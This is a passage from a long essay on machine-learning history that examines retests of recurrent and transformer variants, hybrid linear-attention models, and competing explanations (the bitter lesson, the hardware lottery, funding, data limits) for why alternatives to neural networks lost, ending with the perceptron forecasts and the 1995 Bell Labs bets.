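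How much worse a design performs than the baseline can depend on the metric. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a transformer whose attention used sigmoids instead of a softmax. Its loss on new text was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average accuracy on 12 benchmark tasks was 32.2%, compared with 48.3% for the baseline.

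### Recurrent networks and automated search before 2020

Melis and colleagues compared the LSTM with two newer recurrent designs that had reportedly performed better. One, the recurrent highway network, passes its state through several layers of processing at each step. The other came from an automated search at Google in 2016. Melis and colleagues gave each design the same number of weights and used a tuning program to choose settings such as the gradient step size and the amount of dropout. Tuning one LSTM took about 1,500 trials.

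The table shows perplexities for models of about 24 million weights, though the earlier LSTM had 28 million. Penn Treebank is a small set of newspaper text.

| Design | Penn Treebank, earlier result | Penn Treebank, retest | WikiText-2, retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| Design from automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

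Tuning helped all three designs on Penn Treebank, but it helped the LSTM most and moved it from last place to first. An automated search had chosen one of the other designs using Penn Treebank, which may be why that design did nearly as well as the LSTM there but not on WikiText-2.

The retest was also uneven, because Melis and colleagues tried the LSTM at three depths and each rival at only one. They could not rule out that their setup favoured the LSTM, but thought it more likely that the highway network had already been tuned well by its inventors. On a third dataset, which consisted of Wikipedia text processed character by character, the LSTM and the highway network performed almost equally well.

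Two years later, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested the search methods themselves in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*. These methods use the results of earlier trials to decide which designs to try next. Li and Talwalkar instead picked designs at random and stopped training the weaker ones early. Earlier papers had also used random search as a baseline, but on Penn Treebank one baseline included a single random design and another included eight. Li and Talwalkar tried more than 300, using about as much computing time as DARTS, a leading search method.

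Li and Talwalkar's best random design had a perplexity of 56.4. The published results were 55.7 for DARTS and 56.3 for ENAS, another leading method, but a rerun of the ENAS design gave a worse result, 58.6. A second version of random search trained one set of weights for all designs to share, used those weights to score 2,000 random designs, and retrained the best from scratch. This gave 55.5, better than any earlier search method. When they repeated the procedure with new seeds, they got 56.5, so the lead over DARTS could easily have been due to chance.

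Random picks did nearly as well as optimised ones, which suggests that much of the performance came from people's choice of which designs to include in the search. A hand-designed LSTM with an improved output layer had already reached 54.4. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 search papers from leading conferences since 2018, and none provided all the code, settings and seeds needed to repeat its results exactly.

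### More than 40 changes to the transformer

By 2020 researchers had proposed many changes to the transformer, but most widely used models still had nearly the original design. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues, mostly at Google, rebuilt more than 40 of the changes in one codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021).

"Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?" (2021) compared modified Transformers with a baseline that already included two common improvements to the 2017 design. The baseline had 223 million weights and was trained on about 34 billion tokens of web text. The paper kept either the number of weights or the amount of computation about equal where possible, and nearly always used the same training settings. It trained each model five times for an eighth of the full length to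 measure how much results varied by chance. It then tested the fully trained models on language understanding, summarisation and question answering, and trained separate models to translate English into German.

A selection of the results shows the pattern:

| Design | Weights (millions) | Training steps per second | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline transformer | 223 | 3.50 | 1.838 |
| SwiGLU, a gated activation function | 223 | 3.53 | 1.789 |
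| RMS norm, a simpler way of rescaling each layer's numbers | 223 | 3.68 | 1.821 |
| Mixture of softmaxes at the output | 232 | 2.24 | 1.821 |
| Switch Transformer, which uses a fraction of its weights for each token | 1,100 | 3.18 | 1.758 |
| Evolved Transformer, from an automated search | 217 | 3.09 | 1.863 |
| Lightweight convolution instead of self-attention | 224 | 4.07 | 1.989 |
| Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly | 84 | 0.88 | 2.053 |

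Of the 51 variants in the main results, 15 ended with a lower loss than the baseline, five of them by about 0.01 or less. Some of the changes that clearly helped were small, such as a new activation function. Others added weights or made the model slower. Most of the rest, including the Switch Transformer, had been developed in the same codebase used for the retest.

Narang and colleagues considered five explanations for these results:

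- Their code might be unusual. They thought this unlikely, because a co-inventor of the transformer had written it and it had produced several record results.
- Their tasks might be the wrong ones, but they covered most common uses of the transformer in language processing.
- The new designs might have needed different settings. The team tested this on the Universal Transformer, with 25 other configurations. Only two improved on its first result, and the best cut its early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182.
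- They might have built some designs incorrectly. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct.
- Changes to the transformer often might not carry over to other code and other tasks.

The researchers found the last explanation plausible and conjectured that gains may depend strongly on details of implementation. The success of designs from their own codebase fits this conjecture. But several of the researchers had helped invent those designs, so they may have known best how to make them work.

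Some changes did carry over, which is compatible with the conjecture. SwiGLU and RMS norm later became standard parts of open language models. Zhao and colleagues' 2026 baseline included both, so a later change had to beat a better transformer than the one from 2017.

### Rankings that change with size

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues compared ten families of architecture at up to five sizes each. They trained every model for the same number of steps on the same web text. The plain transformer ranged from 16 million to 2.9 billion weights. The table gives the loss for some of these models.

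| Architecture | Tiny | Base | Large | Extra large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 2.47 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Performer, with simplified attention | 2.88 | 2.23 | 2.16 | not given |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 2.37 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Switch Transformer | 2.01 | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.62 |

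The Evolved Transformer was slightly ahead of the plain transformer at the smallest size, and the convolutional model was close behind, but both were clearly behind the plain transformer at the largest size. The plain transformer improved most steadily with computation, although it was not always the best at a given size. The mixture of softmaxes had a lower loss at every size, but its largest version needed about 75% more computation.

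Performance on tasks diverged even more. When Tay and colleagues enlarged the convolutional model from 741 million to 2.3 billion weights, its loss barely changed, while its score on a set of language-understanding tasks fell from 65.6 to 64.1.

Tay and colleagues describe testing models with 15 million to 40 billion weights, but only the Switch Transformer came near the upper end, and it uses a small part of its weights for each token. The largest models in the other families had about 3 billion weights or fewer. Tay and colleagues also warned that they had scaled the largest Switch model poorly, so its rise in loss from 1.56 to 1.62 is weak evidence about that design.

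### The 2026 retest with repeated runs

Zhao and colleagues, at Tencent, repeated the 2021 exercise in May 2026 with larger models and mostly newer modifications. They report 20 modifications, but their table includes the unmodified baseline in that count, so they tested 19. Each model had about 1.2 billion weights and trained on 23 billion tokens, with the same settings and order of examples. The main measure was average accuracy on the 12 benchmark tasks.

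Three training runs of the baseline, each with a different seed, reached accuracies of 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%. Their average is 48.29%, and their standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread, is 0.21 percentage points. Every other result was expressed as its distance from this average in standard deviations. Softpick, for example, scored 49.22%, which is 0.93 points, or about 4.5 standard deviations, above the baseline average.

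By the usual two-standard-deviation test, six changes helped, six hurt and seven made no detectable difference. Zhao and colleagues then applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 19 comparisons, a result counted only if chance would produce it less than 0.26% of the time. Two of the six improvements passed.

Softpick subtracts an equal share from each attention weight and sets negative results to zero. With three words, the share is a third, so weights of 67%, 24% and 9% become about 34%, 0% and 0%. HybridNorm rescales the numbers in each layer before attention and again after the small ordinary network that follows attention.

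Zhao and colleagues then tried 12 of the changes and the baseline at 3 billion weights:

| Design | Accuracy at 1.2 billion | Standard deviations from baseline | Difference from baseline at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 49.2% | +4.5 | +1.0 points |
| HybridNorm | 49.0% | +3.2 | failed to train |
| QK-Norm, which rescales queries and keys | 48.8% | +2.5 | +1.4 points |
| QK-Norm with a different gated activation | 48.6% | +1.6 | +1.7 points |
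| Baseline | 48.3% | 0 | 0 |
| HyperConnections, simplified | 46.3% | −9.8 | failed to train |
| Sigmoid attention | 32.2% | −77.7 | −18.0 points |

HybridNorm failed with all three seeds, each time between training steps 2,800 and 3,500, which suggests a flaw in the design at this depth and with these settings. That left Softpick as the only change that both passed the corrected test and trained at the larger size.

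Even Softpick's result is less certain than the correction suggests, because the main test treats the standard deviation as exact when it was estimated from only three runs. Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick three times and compared the two sets of runs with a test that allows for this uncertainty. The probability that luck would produce such a gap was 0.53%, which becomes about 10% when multiplied by 19 and would not pass.

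The results from the larger models also complicate the paper's main finding. All seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion weights beat the baseline, including two that had not stood out at the smaller size. But Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, so one unlucky run could have made all seven look better. The ranking also differed between the two sizes, with Softpick falling from first to sixth. Some of these changes may bring real but small gains that this test was too imprecise to rank.

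Zhao and colleagues chose the 19 changes to cover several categories, so the share that failed does not estimate the failure rate of all published ideas. They used one training recipe and did not tune it for individual methods, which avoids favouring any inventor but puts designs that need other settings at a disadvantage. Their code could not support the full HyperConnections design, so they tested a simplified version. Its failure is only weak evidence against the full design, because the inventors had reported gains with the complete version.

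### Recurrent layers since 2020

None of these 19 changes removed attention altogether. Other researchers have tried to, because the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. Many of their designs are recurrent networks that, unlike the LSTM, can be trained in parallel.

Linear attention removes the softmax, so the output for a query q after two words is (q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂, where k and v are the words' keys and values. This equals Sq, where S is the matrix v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ. The layer can therefore add vkᵀ to S for each new word without storing the word, and S stays the same size however long the text is. Each update is linear in the previous S, so a chip can combine many steps at once during training.

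Simple addition mixes old and new information. Suppose a text stores the value 5 under some key and later replaces it with 8. Reading with that key then gives 13. DeltaNet, a later design, first erases what S holds for the key. Gated DeltaNet also lets old content fade:

Sₜ = αSₜ₋₁(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

In this formula, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The network computes α, which sets how much old content to keep, and β, which sets how fully to overwrite. If both are 1 and the key has length 1, reading gives 8.

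State-space models, whose equations come from control engineering, use similar updates. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) traces their development from S4 through Mamba, which made the update depend on the input, to Gated DeltaNet. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), Mamba matched or beat transformers in its developers' early tests at sizes up to 3 billion weights, and RWKV, another recurrent design, reached 14 billion.

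xLSTM is a modern descendant of the LSTM. In *On Subquadratic Architectures*, Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) found it stronger overall than Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet on computer code and numerical forecasting. Their group includes some of xLSTM's developers, so the result needs an independent retest.

### Pure recurrence against mixtures

A matrix of fixed size cannot store every detail of a long text. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by training 72 models on the same data. The models combined six kinds of linear layer with different shares of full attention.

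At 1.3 billion weights, the share of attention layers hardly affected average scores on ordinary language tasks. The best mixture of attention and linear layers for each design scored between 54.7% and 56.5%, and a full transformer scored 54.8%. This comparison slightly favors the mixtures, because each figure is the best of several ratios. Recall of details from a long passage depended much more on that share. Models without full attention scored roughly 0.10 to 0.35, compared with about 0.42 for the transformer. This was the main weakness of pure recurrence, and ordinary language tasks alone would not have revealed it. With one attention layer for every three linear ones, most designs came close to the transformer's recall score or passed it.

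The largest of these comparisons is *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI and others. The researchers took Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion weights, replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, and trained the resulting hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. The layers they replaced could attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens, and the remaining quarter kept full attention.

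The hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens, and its loss on web text with 35% fewer. After the first stage of training, the hybrid was better at mathematics but worse at code. After a second stage, it was ahead in all five main areas. On a test with 64,000 tokens of context, Merrill and colleagues report that the hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9, but part of that gain came from a different method of extending the context. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9, a gain of 6.0 points.

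This was not quite a controlled comparison, since the hybrid had slightly more weights and a somewhat different second stage. Merrill and colleagues therefore also trained smaller models under matched conditions, at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion weights. They fitted the loss with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the uncertainty ranges did not overlap. If the other terms are equal, the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8 times as much data, to reach the same loss.

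With the exponents free to vary, the individual coefficients no longer differed clearly in statistical terms. At 10²² FLOPs, the projected loss was 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the uncertainty range for the difference included zero. The fitted exponents were also too close to tell apart. The evidence supports a useful saving in data, estimated from the fits at up to 1.9 times for a model with 70 billion weights, but this is much smaller than the estimated gains from replacing the LSTM with the transformer.

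Merrill and colleagues think the two kinds of layer complement each other. Attention can look up an exact earlier word, while a recurrent layer can track something that changes step by step, such as the position of a ball under cups that someone keeps swapping. They proved that a hybrid can express some problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can express alone. They also argue that this improves ordinary language modelling, which they acknowledge is a hypothesis.

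Developers have mostly adopted mixtures of recurrent layers and attention. Merrill and colleagues list NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5, and Moonshot's Kimi Linear as examples. In November 2026, *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* still gave the need to retrieve details from long texts as the reason for keeping some full attention. The companies behind the strongest closed models publish little about their architecture, so it is unclear how many of those models use mixtures.

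The Chinese company MiniMax scaled a mixture of linear and full attention to more than 400 billion weights in its MiniMax-01 model, but returned to full attention in its M2 model in October 2025. Its engineers said the mixture had looked as good as full attention on standard benchmarks in small models, and that its weaknesses in multi-step reasoning became clear only in larger models.

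## Why the alternatives lost

Few of the alternatives had the same data, chips and money as neural networks, so researchers still disagree about why the alternatives lost. One explanation is that neural networks make better use of growing computing power. Others are that neural networks happened to suit the available chips, or that they attracted more effort. A fourth, which applies mainly to recent designs, is that architecture matters less than data and scale. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

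### The bitter lesson

The best-known explanation is Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation had always won in the end.

Sutton argues that computing power hardly changes in the year or two a research project lasts, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what the researcher knows about the subject. Over a longer period computation becomes much cheaper, but the built-in knowledge stays the same and often makes the program too complicated to use the extra power. He therefore expects programs that rely on hand-built knowledge to lead at first, then level off and lose to those that rely on search or learning.

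Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" gives chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples of general methods that use more computation beating methods built on human knowledge. The chess example isn't evidence for neural networks in particular, because the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won mainly by searching through moves. Search over explicit rules is a symbolic method, and it has scaled well in constraint solvers too.

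The speech example is also less clear-cut than Sutton suggests. In 1971 DARPA asked for a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and fewer than 10% errors in meaning. Alspector and Dietterich (2020) write in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* that one team at Carnegie Mellon combined many sources of expert knowledge in a system called Hearsay, and another trained a hidden Markov model. Harpy, the system that beat the target within five years, followed the second team's approach but also borrowed several ideas from Hearsay.

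Lenat believed in scale as firmly as Sutton does, but with Cyc he was scaling human labour rather than computation. If computation becomes a thousand times cheaper, a program that learns from text can process a thousand times as much for the same money, but Cyc's staff would still write the same number of assertions a day, at nearly $7 each.

Strategic Computing, DARPA's 1983–1993 programme to build machine intelligence, is a more direct test because the computing power did arrive. *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern Branwen's review of a history of the programme, describes the outcome. Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them per second. DARPA planned for 30,000 rules at 12,000 per second, but nobody could write and organise that many. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the early 1970s, had taken 20 person-years for 475 rules. At that pace, 30,000 rules would take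 about 1,260 person-years.

As Sutton's explanation predicts, other parts of the same programme did benefit from faster computers. Its speech recognisers, which learned from data, were the first of any practical use. Its robot vehicles were slow and easily confused, partly because they lacked the computing power that computer vision needed, but they were forerunners of today's self-driving cars.

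Kernel methods fit the bitter lesson less well. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel has no built-in knowledge of images, whereas a convolutional network does, so on a simple reading of the lesson the support vector machine should have won. It lost partly because 100 times the training computation lets it learn from only five to ten times as many examples, while a neural network of fixed size can learn from 100 times as many.

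A method therefore has to be general and also turn each increase in computation into a worthwhile improvement. Sutton says that the winning methods keep scaling, and he accepts convolution as one of the few built-in ideas that survived. But the scaling requirement makes his lesson hard to use as a forecast, because someone has to measure how a method scales before applying the lesson to it.

N-gram models were general and kept improving with more text, but extra computation did little to improve them once the word sequences had been counted.

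The encyclopedia entry *Bitter lesson* lists some later tests. One looked at 20 years of papers from CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, and found that the field had largely followed Sutton's principles, which is more evidence of what researchers worked on than of what works. A more useful test found that, in reinforcement learning, general techniques for keeping gradient-based training stable did much better than improvements designed specifically for that field.

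### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then at Google, put more weight on hardware. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), she used the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network. Most components of deep learning existed decades before the field accepted it, and she thinks unsuitable hardware caused much of the delay.

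An ordinary processor can follow almost any sequence of instructions, but it carries out only a few at a time and often has to wait for data from memory. A graphics processor has thousands of simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers.

Suppose a neural-network layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, and training uses batches of 100 examples. For each batch, the layer computes 100,000 sums of 1,000 products each. No sum depends on any other, so thousands of arithmetic units can work at once. The layer also does these 100 million multiplications with only 1.1 million numbers (a million weights and 100,000 inputs), and the chip can use each weight 100 times after fetching it.

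The main calculation in a neural network is dense matrix multiplication, in which the matrices have few zeros to skip and the location of every number is fixed in advance. A rule-based system is poorly suited to graphics processors because each step depends on which rule has just been applied.

Manufacturers developed graphics processors for video games and other graphics, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores for a network that learned to recognise cats. According to Hooker, another group did the same task a year later with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

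Software mattered too. Until the mid-1990s, universities expected AI students to master LISP or Prolog, programming languages well suited to logic. Neural networks were awkward to write in either, so most people working on them used lower-level languages such as C++. Good software for deep networks began to appear only in the early 2000s.

Symbolic AI lost even though it had machines designed for it, which suggests that hardware did not decide the outcome. Japan's Fifth Generation project built computers for logical inference, which the project's own description, *Aim of the Project*, calls the core of future information processing. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project received ¥54.15 billion between 1982 and 1992 and employed about 100 young engineers. The project did not turn logic programming into a general method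 for AI.

Neural networks also had their own chips. Intel designed two around 1990, with DARPA's involvement, but Alspector and Dietterich report that ordinary digital chips improved so quickly that they overtook the specialised ones. Kernel methods are another difficulty for Hooker's explanation. They compare every training example with every other, which is largely a dense matrix multiplication, so graphics processors should have helped them too.

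Capsule networks are a better example of Hooker's point. Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google had trouble training them with existing tools. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), they argue that engineers keep making five-year-old benchmarks run faster, which makes new ideas harder to explore.

Adrian Colyer's summary of their paper explains the problem. Programs for graphics processors get most of their speed from a small set of hand-tuned routines for common operations, such as standard convolutions. Capsules need a different kind of convolution, with extra dimensions, that none of these routines performs. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but on graphics processors there were two unattractive options:

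- A program could generate a new routine automatically. Such programs handled only small pieces of code, and the results were often slow. In a test with an ordinary convolution, the routine was still slower by a factor of eight after an hour's search.
- Researchers could assemble the capsule operation from existing routines. This was easier and ran faster, but it copied and rearranged about 100 times as much data as necessary.

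Better code could recover some of the lost speed. Nair and Jiang (2018), in *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, used one of the automatic tools to make training 2.2 times faster.

Slow training must have limited how many capsule designs people could try, but it doesn't explain why most of the capsules in deeper networks stopped responding, which is a fault in the design and would occur on any chip. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) contradicts one of the main advantages people had claimed for capsules, and slow training doesn't explain that result either. Hooker herself acknowledges how hard it is to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

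She expects the problem to get worse as chips become more specialised. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for models that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips made for transformers could hold back text diffusion models, which revise a whole passage in several steps instead of writing one word after another.

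Researchers can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which would help create a market for them. Researchers can also redesign an idea to fit existing chips. The transformer's inventors chose a design that trains in parallel, as do the recurrent layers that have recently become popular. In these cases "lottery" is misleading, because the designers knew what the hardware could do and planned for it.

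### Money and fashion

Another explanation is that researchers and funders followed fashion and never gave the alternatives a fair trial. If so, the better-funded approach should usually win, and a neglected one should catch up when it gets similar resources.

Funding in the early decades contradicts this. DARPA provided most of the American funding for AI from the 1960s to the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), and for a long time nearly all of it went to approaches other than neural networks. Project MAC, an early programme at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. Federal funding for neural networks dried up after 1970 and did not return until the late 1980s.

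The budgets of the 1980s are the easiest to compare. Times Higher Education's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (2004) reports historians' estimate that DARPA spent just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing, or about $100 million a year. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* notes that the program also covered computer architectures, a new type of chip and robotic vehicles, so not all of the money went to symbolic AI. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which focused more narrowly on logic, cost about $417 million, or roughly $42 million a year.

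In November 1988 DARPA announced that it would spend $33 million on neural networks over 17 months, or about $23 million a year, including hardware development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* reported that a study for DARPA had just recommended spending more than $400 million over eight years. Popular Science's *From the archives* counted more than 100 companies working on neural networks at about that time.

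Symbolic AI had far more money than neural networks for most of two decades. It produced some valuable programs, but no general method. Gwern's review reports that DART, a planning system from the Strategic Computing programme, saved the US military more money in the first Gulf War than the entire programme had cost.

Fashion better explains why neural networks slumped in the late 1990s. DARPA's neural-network programme lasted eight years, and Alspector and Dietterich say that neural networks showed "clear superiority" in its evaluations at recognising speech, military targets and sonar signals. Researchers still moved to support vector machines and other statistical methods, which had a firmer mathematical basis. Alspector had built neural-network chips, so he is not neutral, but his account agrees with what Simard and LeCun remember.

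Neural networks recovered while they were still unfashionable. In 2004 the Canadian research organisation CIFAR agreed to start a programme on neural computation, which Geoffrey Hinton led for ten years. Its early members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, according to CIFAR (2024). DARPA began a deep-learning programme in 2009. Very large budgets came only after AlexNet, which its inventors had trained on two gaming graphics cards. If a method's advantage is big enough, researchers can sometimes demonstrate it on a small budget.

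Since then, the funding imbalance has favoured neural networks. Hooker cites an estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, cost more than $12 million. Without adjusting for inflation, that is over a third of what DARPA had planned to spend on all its neural-network research over 17 months. Nobody has spent close to this much on training a capsule network or an HTM system.

The argument that alternatives lost because they received less effort is strongest for designs from the past fifteen years or so. These competed with methods that thousands of people had tuned, and their results at small sizes don't show how well they would do with equal attention. The argument is weak for expert systems, which received substantial effort.

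### Gwern's Catch-22

Gwern argues in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* that these explanations together describe a trap that could have held neural networks back even if nobody had been prejudiced against them.

When data and computation are scarce, a general method does worse than rivals with built-in knowledge, so it gets little funding. Without funding, its supporters cannot run the experiments needed to make it work. Its poor record then seems to justify the lack of funding, even though the experiments get cheaper every year.

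Gwern thinks the supercomputers of the time could have produced impressive neural networks years before AlexNet if people had known the right techniques. But finding those techniques required running many networks that failed, and no funder would pay for so many failures on a supercomputer.

As a hypothetical example, suppose it takes 1,000 attempts to find a design and settings that work. At $10,000 an attempt, the search costs $10 million, with no working result until the end. At $10 an attempt on a gaming card, it costs $10,000, which a small university group can afford. The group could also afford a single $10,000 attempt, but it would not know in advance which one would succeed.

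Neural network research has produced many small discoveries of this kind. The rectified linear unit, better starting weights and a forget-gate bias of 1 are simple to describe, but they made a large difference and were hard to predict from theory. Gwern adds that some useful ideas appeared too early to have any effect. Researchers introduced residual networks, in which signals can skip layers, in the 1980s and reinvented them in 2015. He thinks the field had plenty of good ideas but too few results to identify them.

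He goes too far in concluding that neural networks could not have won in the 1970s even if someone had introduced backpropagation in the 1950s. Papert thought the celebrated networks of the 1980s could have run easily on the computers of 1970, and LeCun's networks were reading cheques long before researchers had cheap graphics processors. An earlier start would probably have led to useful small networks sooner, though not to anything like AlexNet.

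Supporters of almost any failed approach can also use Gwern's argument and say that the right techniques are still waiting for cheaper experiments. A graph showing that an approach improves faster than its rivals as it grows would distinguish a promising failure from an ordinary one. Gwern admits that he can't remember seeing such a graph for neural networks, though LeCun's tests on photographs of toys in the mid-2000s came close to providing one.

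### Data and scale as a shared limit

Many newer designs match or nearly match the transformer, which suggests that something other than architecture limits performance.

James Betker, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote in a 2023 blog post that he had trained many generative models, and that almost all of those trained on the same data ended up at the same point, given enough weights and training time. If he is right, switching between reasonably good architectures should make little difference compared with changing the data.

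The best evidence comes from image recognition, where transformers' apparent lead over convolutional networks came largely from more data and computation. Many researchers had concluded from that lead that convolutional networks could not compete at large sizes. In 2023 Samuel Smith and three co-workers at DeepMind trained a family of convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images, using amounts of computation similar to those used for transformers. The best network reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as transformers trained with comparable computation.

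In language models, too, most changes to the transformer made little difference in the retests, and Kaplan and colleagues found the same when they varied its width and depth. The gap that Merrill and colleagues projected between their hybrid and the transformer at 10²² FLOPs is only about 4% in perplexity.

These gaps are small partly because every language model has the same minimum loss, so good models have less room to differ as they approach it.

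But if the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted are extrapolated to the same 10²² FLOPs, the LSTM's perplexity is about 75% higher than the transformer's. Betker's rule seems to apply only to designs that can make good use of the whole input, which the LSTM can't do with long texts. Models with similar average scores can also differ in particular abilities. For example, purely recurrent models had weak recall in experiments by Wang and colleagues.

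A more basic objection is that these designs may share a limit because they share an approach. Smith's convolutional networks and Merrill's hybrids are neural networks trained by backpropagation, and the language models among them all learned by predicting the next token of similar text. Their similar results show that architecture matters less than people thought within this paradigm, but are little evidence about a system with a different objective or learning rule. Children and BPL both learned from less data than neural networks needed, so the amount of data needed depends partly on the learner.

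### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" implies that, as computation grows, a method with more built-in human knowledge will start ahead and then level off. To test this, researchers would have to greatly increase the computation given to two methods without adding human knowledge to either. If the method with more built-in knowledge kept its lead through, say, a thousandfold increase, that would be strong evidence against Sutton.

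Comparing arithmetic operations with running time helps test the hardware lottery explanation. If a design needs fewer operations than its rival to reach the same accuracy but takes longer to run, the available chips or software don't suit it. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations, and the LSTM still did worse than the transformer. Its slow, step-by-step training therefore can't be the only reason it lost.

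If one method has been tuned less than another, it should gain more from further tuning. If the baseline stops improving after 100 trials and the new design is still improving after 500, the comparison ended too early. Melis and colleagues were able to run 1,500 trials for an LSTM of 24 million weights. Even a few full trials take too much compute at the size of today's largest models, so unequal tuning is hardest to rule out at that scale, where the comparisons matter most.

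Testing for a shared limit requires a model that learns from the same text in a different way. Text diffusion models are a partial test because they have a different training objective, but most are still transformers trained by backpropagation. In 2025 Mihir Prabhudesai and co-workers at Carnegie Mellon trained diffusion models and ordinary next-word models on repeated passes through small collections of text. The next-word models soon stopped improving, while the diffusion models kept learning and eventually reached a lower loss, though they needed much more computation. If this also happens with much larger collections, part of the limit that today's language models share comes from predicting the next word rather than from the text.

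## Predictions that neural networks would have to be replaced, and how they fared

Both critics and supporters of neural networks have made forecasts, and enough time has passed to check many of them. The most useful forecasts give a date and describe an event clearly enough that we can tell whether it happened. Others have no deadline, or predict only the end of one kind of neural network.

### The perceptron, 1958

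Supporters of neural networks made some of the earliest wrong predictions. In July 1958 the US Navy, which paid for Rosenblatt's research, showed reporters a simulated perceptron that had learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected to spend about a year and $100,000 building a perceptron that could read and write. It expected later machines to walk, talk, reproduce themselves and be conscious. Gary Marcus recalls in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) that the *New Yorker* called Rosenblatt's system "capable of what amounts to thought".

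The machine Rosenblatt demonstrated in 1960 had 400 light sensors and could learn to recognise letters and simple shapes, but it could not read or write text, so the forecast with a deadline failed. Rosenblatt also expected later perceptrons to recognise people and translate speech instantly, and neural networks now do both. LeCun told Mitchell that even he was shocked when colleagues at Facebook used a convolutional network to identify faces among millions. These later predictions came true after about half a century, but they could hardly have failed because they had no deadline.

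### Two bets at Bell Labs, 1995

On 14 March 1995, Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik made two bets about neural networks. Jackel headed the Bell Labs research group where LeCun built his digit readers, and Vapnik was the leading advocate of support vector machines. According to Neuron Makers' *Rejection*, an online history, LeCun witnessed the bets and the stake was a fancy dinner.

Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why big neural networks worked well on large datasets, meaning that there would be a theory with clear conditions and bounds. A bound is a guarantee that the error rate on new examples will stay below some figure. Vapnik bet that there would be no such theory, and added that he would still win if he found it himself.

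The standard bounds on error rate at the time grew with the number of weights. LeNet-5 had about 60,000 weights and was trained on 60,000 images. The bounds allowed such a network an error rate of 100%, but its actual error rate was below 1%.

Nobody closed this gap by 2000, so Jackel lost the bet. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) reports that Vapnik was still criticising deep learning as ad hoc. A year later, Chiyuan Zhang and co-workers showed why a theory was so hard to find. They gave training images random labels, and standard networks learned to reproduce those labels almost perfectly. A network trained this way can only guess on new images. A bound on a network's error on new images that depends only on the network and the number of examples must also hold for random labels, so it cannot explain why the same network does well with real ones.

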